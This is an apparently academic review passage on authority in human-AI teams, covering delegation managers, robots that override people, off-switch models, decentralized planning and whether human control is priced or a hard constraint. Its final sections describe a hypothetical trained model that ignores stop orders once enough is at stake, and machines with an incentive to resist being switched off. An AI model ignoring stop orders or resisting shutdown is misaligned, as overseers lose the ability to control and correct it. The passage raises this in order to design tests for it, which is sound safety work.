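The robot in the workshop both assigned the work and did some of it. A separate program can also have the authority to assign work. In *Optimizing Delegation Between Human and AI Collaborative Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) train a manager that decides whether the human or the machine acts next. The manager's state is the team's position in a grid, and its action is the choice of an agent, d. Each agent already has a fixed policy, so the manager can treat it as part of the environment, like the human partner in the kitchen.

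The agents move one, two or three squares per turn and sometimes make mistakes. Every turn has a cost, c_d, that depends on the agent. The manager receives 100 − c_d when the team reaches the goal, −1 − c_d for an ordinary turn, −10 − c_d if the agent hits a wall, and −100 − c_d if time runs out.

Suppose the goal is six squares away in a straight line and neither agent makes mistakes. A slow agent moves one square for a penalty of 1, and a fast agent moves three for a penalty of 7. Ignoring discounting, the slow agent earns 5 × (−2) + 99 = 89 and the fast one earns −8 + 93 = 85, so the manager should choose the slow agent. If the penalties were swapped, the slow agent would earn 53 and the fast one 97, so the manager should choose the fast one. In the simulations, the trained manager did better than a weak baseline, a manager that chose at random.

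This manager has to choose an agent before every move. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, 2024) presents a manager that intervenes only when the team breaks a rule. In a simulated car, the rules concern speed, distance to other vehicles and collisions. An intervention function β(s) equals 1 in states that break a rule or end the trip, and 0 in all other states. At each intervention, the manager sees the current situation and picks a driver, possibly the same one as before, who stays in control until the next intervention. The manager's transition probabilities therefore give the chance of each possible next intervention state and leave out the states in between.

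At the end of the trip, the manager receives

R = [goal reached] − tanh(δ × Σ ρ_x c_x)

The first term is 1 if the car reached its goal and 0 otherwise. For each type of violation x, ρ_x is its relative frequency and c_x is its weight, which is 5 for speeding, 20 for getting too close and 75 for a collision. The function tanh keeps the total penalty below 1. The paper gives δ as 300, but multiplying by 300 would make the penalty almost 1 for any violation, so speeding would count as much as a collision. Dividing by 300 gives more sensible values. If half the violations were speeding and half were getting too close, the penalty would be about 0.04.

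Both drivers in the tests were programs. The "human" could be distracted or see poorly at night, and the "AI" could miss cars of a certain color. They had to cross an intersection while two other cars mostly did not try to avoid them. When one driver detected every car within range, the manager learned to rely on that driver. When both had weaknesses, switching between them sometimes did much better than either alone. In the best case, the success rate on left turns was 175% higher than the better driver's.

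For example, suppose a turn has two dangerous moments. The human gets through the first 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and the AI's rates are reversed. Either one alone succeeds in 27% of turns, but a manager that always picks the better driver for each moment succeeds in 81%. The large percentage gain in the experiment also depended on the drivers being poor. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the better driver must have completed at most about 36% of left turns alone.

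The manager has authority over the human driver, who can't refuse its choice or take back the wheel. In Flip-Team, the driver could try to override the car at any time. The manager also has no access to the driver's rewards, so if a driver speeds to get a passenger to a hospital, the manager registers a violation and may give control to the car. The designer effectively decides what matters on the trip by choosing the rules and penalties.

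### A robot that predicts whether people will accept its help

People may also resist a robot that has the right to override them. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) study this in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, using a game where a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. If the robot steps on slippery ice, it falls into a hole and returns to the start. The person recognizes slippery squares 90% of the time in clear conditions but only 40% in fog, while the robot is right 75% of the time in both.

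After the person chooses a move, the robot can carry it out, block it or replace it with a different one. The person can then accept or oppose the robot's decision. The robot treats the person's willingness to comply as a hidden part of the state in a POMDP. It represents its belief with beta distributions, which are easy to update. In the simplest case, a robot that starts with no idea how willing the person is, and then sees the person accept four interventions and oppose one, would estimate a 5/7 (71%) chance of compliance. It uses such estimates to simulate how the person might respond to each of its options.

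The first study compared styles of intervention by a robot that followed a fixed rule for when to intervene. Among the 29 people in the analysis, teams scored highest when the robot replaced the person's move, but most people liked this style least. They preferred a robot that blocked the move and explained why, although explanations didn't significantly improve the score. In a second study with 25 different people, the adaptive robot scored higher than one that followed the fixed rule, and 68% of people liked it best. The samples were small, and Natarajan and colleagues report that two of their four main tests had low statistical power, including the one for preferences in the second study.

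These results seem to conflict with those from the workshop, perhaps because the robots had different kinds of authority. The workshop robot took over a tedious job before the work began, while the robot on the lake canceled moves that people had already chosen. People may welcome being relieved of a tedious job but resent having their choices overruled. The Overcooked players who chose their cook's priorities also valued control, but exercising it took them little effort.

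Like the coaching program for teams of equals, this robot learns nothing about the task itself from a refusal, even in clear conditions, when the person can judge the ice better than the robot can.

### When the final say helps

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people working with AI to each working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that it covered 106 experiments, and that the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Relative to the better one, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 when people were better and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) adds that the losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making a decision.

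Whether a person with the final say improves an AI's decisions depends on their relative skill. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, and the person reverses 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the reversals raise accuracy from 60% to 69% (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3). If the AI is right 90% of the time, they lower accuracy from 90% to 88.5%. To improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, the person must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one.

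Experts don't necessarily manage this. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged tutors' responses with help from GPT-4 models. They did better than people without help but worse than the AI alone, and experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions. One reason may be that people treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests on information they already have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this error. It finds that when the overlap is large, having the AI advise the human is never the best arrangement, and either the human or the AI should decide alone.

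The human's final say can still be valuable. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly. Picking the team's best AI for each question would have given about 75%, and people alone got just over a third right. The people gave a final answer that differed from both AI responses only 7.7% of the time.

These comparisons provide little evidence about what would happen if the AI had the final say. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) point out that few of the experiments in the meta-analysis delegated authority to an AI in a structured way. They varied the AI's authority in their own experiment, in which 243 people, in groups of three, traded colored chips that each person valued differently. Everyone played one game with each of three kinds of help from the same language model: an adviser that recommended a move, a coach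 that commented on the person's planned move, and a delegate that made the move without the person being able to veto it. On each turn, people could choose whether to use the help.

When participants were asked which they would use again, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest wanted none. Yet only the delegate seemed to raise the group's gains from trade. Groups without AI achieved 54% of the possible gains, and access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the adviser. The evidence for the delegate's effect is weak (p = .033, or .10 after correcting for multiple comparisons), and the groups without AI came from an earlier study.

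Zhu and colleagues argue that people spoiled the AI's good offers by changing or ignoring them. Their data only partly support this. Accepted trades that began with AI help were about as numerous with the adviser as with the delegate, and nearly as valuable. The larger difference was in trades that people proposed without help, which were more valuable in games where the delegate was available. Waiting for the model also used about 11 seconds of a person's 60-second turn, which put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage. Each player had their own payoff, so the results may not apply to a team with a common reward.

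A team can give a human the final say on some decisions and an AI agent the final say on others. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) tracks who decided on each idea in a team of a person and several AI agents. The lead agent made 53 to 58% of the decisions and the human 31 to 38%. But when members decided on someone else's idea, the human made 51 to 55% of the decisions. The study doesn't compare this with other ways of dividing decisions.

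## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases differ in the human's authority and in how much the agents have in common. Agents can share a reward, beliefs and information. The reward defines success. Beliefs are estimates of how the world works, such as the chance of an accident. Information is what each agent has observed, including the goal if only one of them knows it.

| Case | Human's authority | Reward | Beliefs | Information | How the model represents the human | Tests with people |
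|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | No human | Shared | Shared | Differs | – | None |
| Kitchen | None (in one study, sets the robot's priorities) | Shared | Shared | Shared | Policy learned from people or from simulated partners | Several studies |
| Office | Final say if they answer in time, can forbid actions | Shared | Shared | Differs | Speed and quality of answers | About ten users for seven months |
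| Robots with an operator | Approves, overrides, drives or commands | Shared | Mostly shared | Often differs | Chances of approval, override and success | 30 people in one study |
| Car | Can take over at any time | Shared | Differ in some models | Shared | A perfect teammate, or a best response based on the driver's own beliefs | None |
| Building task | Sets the goal | Shared, but only the human knows it | Shared | Differs | Imitation combined with search | 16 people |
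| Off switch | Stops or replaces an action | Usually shared | Shared | Usually differs | Rational or error-prone chooser | None |
| Workshop | Assigns all, some or none of the tasks | Shared | Shared | Shared | No model, a real participant | 24 people |

The agents nominally share a reward in every case, but most often they don't have the same information. The evidence from real people is weakest for cases where the human has the strongest rights, such as the right to take control or switch the machine off. No participant in these experiments took control from a real car or switched off a machine that had an incentive to resist.

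### When authority is worth having

If the agents share all three things and a single planner chooses their policies jointly, a rule about authority can't raise the highest reward the team can attain.

To see why, let h be everything the agents have observed so far. A joint policy π picks the actions π(h), and the rule turns these into the actions that the agents carry out, g(π(h)). If the human can correct the machine, for example, g replaces the machine's action with the human's correction. But everybody knows h, so the planner could have picked the corrected action in the first place. The team could therefore get every result that is possible under the rule without it:

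max V(g ∘ π) ≤ max V(π), with each maximum taken over all joint policies π

V is the expected total reward. The two sides are equal if the rule still allows a best joint policy. Otherwise, the rule makes the team worse off. At the two bridges, requiring the human to drive on snow left the reward at 81, while requiring the human to drive everywhere lowered it to 70.

This argument holds only if the rule gives the agents no new abilities. Flip-Team, the game about taking over a car, seems to contradict it. The driver and the car share everything, yet in one situation an override costs 4.5 while doing nothing and an agreed handover both cost 5. The override helps because it avoids the cost of the car's request, not because it is reserved for the human. Suppose the car could also take over without agreement, at its usual cost of 3 and with an 80% chance of success. If the car would save 5 by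 driving, taking over would cost 0.2 × 5 + 3 = 4 on average, compared with 5 for the alternatives. Denying the car this option can only make the team's best result worse.

Authority can help once one of the conditions fails. In the kitchen, no planner can choose the person's policy. A robot whose partner walks clockwise 70% of the time earns 14 on average, but the pair would earn 20 if one cook, no matter which, could set the direction for both.

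The workshop is similar because the participants could have worked out the robot's schedule themselves but needed much longer. The robot's authority mattered mainly because whoever assigned the jobs also had to do the calculation. A person who simply approved the robot's schedule might have saved nearly as much time.

If the agents have different information, it matters who is in charge. The two robots with 80% sensors earn 6.4 when each follows its own reading and 8 when robot 2 follows robot 1, because robot 1's choice reveals its reading. Following a leader is an imperfect substitute for sharing readings. With a third robot, a team that pooled its readings and went with the majority would earn 8.96, while a team that followed one leader would still earn 8.

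In the office, the building task, the off switch and many of the operator models, the human has private knowledge of when they will arrive, which house they want, whether an action is good or where the animal is trapped. Authority allows this knowledge to affect the outcome. The sensors also have private readings, so it might help if sensor 2 could turn sensor 3, although sensor 2 would give its orders without knowing what sensor 3 had seen. In contrast, the warehouse operator had the right to stop the robot, but this right was useless until they learned about the broken bracket from the robot's request.

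In some of the car models, the driver and the car have different beliefs, so the value of an override depends on who is right. In the three-lane example, overriding a car in the fast lane raises the reward from 0 to 0.5 if the driver's accident estimates are correct, but lowers it from 8 to 0.5 if the car's are. The right to override therefore helps on average here only if the driver is right more than 94% of the time. Without a penalty for overriding, this threshold would be 75%.

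The last condition is that the agents share a reward. Without a shared reward, the team has no single value that authority could raise, and a veto helps whoever holds it. If an action is worth 5 to the machine and −20 to the human, the human's veto leaves both with 0. People often want an off switch because they fear such conflicts, but none of the eight cases is built around one. The closest are the cook with its own bonuses and the passenger who disagrees with their earlier self.

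### What a model can express and how compactly

If an authority rule is just a function applied to the agents' choices, researchers may not need special models for it. Banik and Hovakimyan say that Flip-Team is strategically equivalent to a multi-agent MDP. But Shekhar and colleagues say that their framework handles shifts of initiative "beyond what symmetric multi-agent formulations can succinctly represent".

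The two statements are compatible because the first is about which processes a model can express, while the second, which uses the word "succinctly", is about how long the description has to be. Shekhar and colleagues also prove that their framework reduces to a standard MDP, so they don't claim it can express anything new.

The difference in length can be large. Suppose a task has 1,000 states, four levels of autonomy and three levels of human attention, and the human and the robot each have five actions. That makes 12,000 combined states and 25 joint actions, so a single table of transition probabilities has 12,000 × 25 × 12,000 = 3.6 billion entries.

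Now suppose that the task responds only to whichever agent is in control, that attention responds only to the robot's action, and that the level of autonomy responds to both agents' actions. Three smaller tables are then enough:

| Table | Entries |
|---|---|
| Task, for each agent in control | 2 × 1,000 × 5 × 1,000 = 10,000,000 |
| Attention | 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 |
| Level of autonomy | 4 × 25 × 4 = 400 |

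They describe exactly the same process with about 360 times fewer numbers.

This saving comes from the structure of the problem, and an ordinary multi-agent MDP can use it too. Guestrin and colleagues had already split large models into small tables for teams of equals. Shekhar and colleagues cite three earlier works as typically assuming symmetric agents, but of these only van der Pol and colleagues' network has symmetry built in. Its guarantee wouldn't apply to a team in which only one agent can override the other. The claim about succinctness is therefore plausible for models that enforce symmetry, but Shekhar and colleagues' abstract doesn't prove it for multi-agent MDPs in general.

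A specialized model can still be useful for other reasons. Banik and Hovakimyan model the problem as a game because this gives explicit thresholds for switching control, which a designer can read and check. In linear systems with quadratic costs, the same thresholds apply wherever the car is in its lane. A general MDP algorithm would find the same decisions but might return them as a long list of states. Banik and Hovakimyan also expect the game to extend more naturally to agents with different information.

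An MMDP can express a simple right to override, but some of the cases need a richer model. Private information, such as a blueprint that only the human can see, calls for a Dec-POMDP. Disagreement, such as a driver having their own accident estimates, calls for a second set of probabilities or a game with two reward functions. A leader's commitment concerns the order in which the agents choose their policies, which the MMDP tuple doesn't include.

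### Planning from the top of a hierarchy

Differences between agents can also make planning easier. Planning for the sensors was hard largely because no sensor knew what the others had seen. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which each agent knows everything the agent below it knows, so the top agent has everyone's observations and the bottom agent has only its own. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) separates a team's common information, which all agents have, from each agent's private information. In such a hierarchy, the common information is what the bottom agent knows.

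One example is a line of self-driving vehicles in which each passes its data to the one behind, so the front vehicle is at the bottom of the hierarchy and the back vehicle is at the top. The top vehicle can't override the others, so the hierarchy is based on information rather than authority.

A planner that works before the task begins must give each agent a decision rule, which specifies an action for every history the agent might have observed. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) shows that, even without a hierarchy, the planner can choose these rules one agent at a time and still find the best joint policy. But it has to choose among whole rules, and an agent with two actions and 16 possible histories has 2^16 = 65,536 of them. In a hierarchy, the planner can consider each history separately, so it has only 16 × 2 = 32 history-action pairs to evaluate for the same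 agent.

In the locked-door example, robot 1 is at the bottom, and robot 2 sees robot 1's reading as well as its own. Robot 2 also knows robot 1's policy, so it can work out which door robot 1 will choose.

The planner starts at the top, with robot 2. Suppose robot 1 has read "left" and will go left. If robot 2 has also read "left", going left is worth 9.4 on average. If it has read "right", the two readings cancel out and going left is worth 5. Going right is worth 0 either way, because the robots would be at different doors. Robot 2 should therefore go left whichever it has read.

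The planner then moves down to robot 1. After robot 1 reads "left", robot 2 will get the same reading 68% of the time, so going left is worth 0.68 × 9.4 + 0.32 × 5 ≈ 8. If robot 1 went right instead, robot 2 would follow, so going right is worth 2. Robot 1 should therefore go left, and by symmetry it should go right after reading "right".

The planner never had to account for what robot 1 would do after a different reading, because robot 2 always has the reading that robot 1 received. If it didn't, each robot's best action would depend on the other's whole decision rule.

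Peralez and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best joint decision rule for each step, given the team's later plans. The amount of computation it saves grows quickly with the size of the problem. With two agents, two actions, two observations and three steps, there can be up to 4,096 joint histories. A method that ignored the hierarchy might have to compare 2^4096 joint decision rules, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The new method needs on the order of 65,000 operations. It also merges histories that lead to the same beliefs, which reduces the work further.

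The tests used standard problems with a horizon of 30 steps and a time limit of 30 minutes. The table compares the method with a planner that uses integer programming, an established way to search through decision rules without listing them all. The times are for one update of the planner's estimates.

| Problem | Agents | New method: time | New method: reward | Integer programming: time | Integer programming: reward |
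|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors with a tiger behind one | 3 | 1.05 s | 262.5 | 142 s | 218.8 |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 0.19 s | 310.1 | 836 s | 283.1 |
| Recycling robots | 8 | 138 s | 600.0 | Out of time | – |
| Shared broadcast channel | 4 | 0.07 s | 24.9 | 223 s | 24.9 |
| Shared broadcast channel | 10 | 140 s | 27.8 | Out of time | – |
| Meeting in a 3 × 3 grid | 2 | 0.61 s | 24.4 | 1,329 s | 24.3 |

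With four recycling robots, the new planner is more than 4,000 times as fast. Two learning methods could also handle the larger teams, but the better one scored only 244 with eight recycling robots. Both learning methods did about as well as the new planner in problems where the agents hardly depend on each other.

The hierarchy removes one level of exponential growth, but the number of joint histories still grows exponentially with the number of agents and steps. In the tiger problem, going from four agents to six increased the time for an update from 6 seconds to 913.

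Peralez and colleagues call this structure "a dominant management style in our society" and mention corporations, governments and armies. But their definition requires superiors to have instant, free access to everything their subordinates see and do. Few managers have such access; the fire chief in the control room, for example, didn't know which street was blocked.

The assistance game fits best, because the human sees everything the assistant sees and also knows the goal, which puts the human at the top. This one-sided structure made assistance games easier than other Dec-POMDPs, and Peralez and colleagues extend it to more than two agents. The warehouse case doesn't fit, because the robot knows about the bracket and the operator knows what each outcome is worth. The operating system example doesn't either, because the human knows the version and the machine knows the code. As with other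 joint plans, a person at the top may not follow the policy the method computes for them.

### Teams that are sometimes in contact

Agents may also share information only some of the time. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) adds to the Dec-POMDP a probability distribution over how long each agent will be out of contact. Agents in contact pool their histories and follow a central policy, while the others follow their own. The distribution can depend on the state and on the agents' actions, so a boat might rejoin the others by leaving an area where its signals are jammed. In many earlier models, agents' movements don't affect whether they can communicate later.

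The table shows the rewards under the best policies, with planning time in brackets. In the evacuation problem, aircraft and boats carry patients from aid stations to hospitals.

| Problem | Steps | Never in contact | Sometimes in contact | Always in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.2 (271 s) | 34.7 (under 1 s) | 60.5 (under 1 s) |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 (29 s) | −7.07 (49 s) | −6.98 (37 s) |
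| Box pushing | 4 | 98.6 (18 s) | 99.6 (under 1 s) | 99.6 (under 1 s) |
| Mars rovers, beacons at survey sites | 6 | 18.6 (4 s) | 18.6 (143 s) | 20.1 (3 s) |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 (2 s) | 6.36 (33 s) | 6.62 (1 s) |

Occasional contact helps a lot in the evacuation problem, where the team gets 96% of the reward it would get with permanent contact, but it doesn't help in the firefighting problem. Its effect on planning time also varies. Contact can simplify planning by giving the agents a common belief again, but the planner also has to prepare for both contact and no contact. At stage 8 of the tiger problem, it has to consider up to 589,824 partial plans, compared with 1,536 if the agents are never in contact.

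Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that the model is NEXP-complete, like the Dec-POMDP. It can't be easier than the Dec-POMDP in the worst case, because it includes teams that are never in contact. They also call it equivalent to a fully centralized model, but this equivalence is about what the models can express. A central controller can imitate agents that are out of contact if its observations include every history the agents might have. In the tiger problem, each agent has 6^8 possible histories after eight steps, or about 1.7 million. A central controller free to use all this information wouldn't imitate the agents, because it could earn 60.5 instead of 34.7.

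These experiments do not involve authority, but the model might suit an operator who can reach a drone only part of the time. The drone would follow the operator's decisions while the link works and its own policy otherwise.

How asymmetry affects the difficulty of planning therefore depends on the kind of asymmetry. A right to override leaves planning about as hard. A fixed human model and nested information both make it easier, although the assistant's planning problem is still PSPACE-complete when the goal is hidden. Different beliefs make planning harder, as in the problem of the car and its driver, which is NP-hard.

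### Authority as a price or as a constraint

A designer who wants a machine to respect the human's authority can put a price on ignoring it. The machine then maximizes

expected reward − λ × expected number of violations

where λ is the price of one violation. Suppose the price of ignoring a stop order is 50. The machine will stop if finishing the task is worth 40, but not if it is worth 60. Most of the models in the eight cases treat the human's involvement in a similar way. The driver's effort in Flip-Team, the penalty for an override and the operator's time are all amounts that a large enough reward can outweigh.

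The alternative is to treat the human's authority as a constraint. The machine first rules out every option that violates it, then compares the rest by their reward. The office users' ban on moving meetings to lunchtime worked this way.

Microsoft has proposed a ranking of this kind for its own AI models. In September 2026, it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* amid growing industry concern about keeping future AI under human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The code is meant to guide the development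 of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

When outcomes are uncertain, a strict ranking can rule out a valuable plan because of a tiny risk. Suppose a plan is worth 100 but carries a one-in-a-million chance that the machine will miss a stop order. Doing nothing has no such risk, so a machine that puts control strictly first would do nothing. With a penalty of λ for missing a stop order, it would go ahead unless λ were above 100 million.

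Designers can soften the ranking by setting a limit on the risk, such as one missed order in 100,000 tasks, and letting the machine maximize reward within it. A penalty for each missed order could normally produce the same behavior, but its size would have to change with the stakes. If every task became 100 times as valuable, the matching penalty would also be 100 times as large. The limit would keep the machine as careful as before, whereas a penalty fixed in advance would lead it to take more risks.

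A constraint, like any other authority rule, can't raise the best attainable reward if the model is right and the agents share everything. Even when they don't share everything, it can lower the reward. In the operating system example, a ban on running code without asking lowers the average payoff by 0.5. But if running code unasked could do damage worth 100 that the designer left out of the model, the ban would be worthwhile as long as asking prevented such damage more than once in 200 decisions.

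Writing a constraint into a code of conduct doesn't ensure that a trained model will have it. Training might instead teach the model to assign a large but finite penalty to ignoring people, which would look the same in everyday tasks. Developers could test for this by giving the model stop orders in tasks of increasing importance. A model that has learned only a penalty should start to ignore the orders once enough is at stake.
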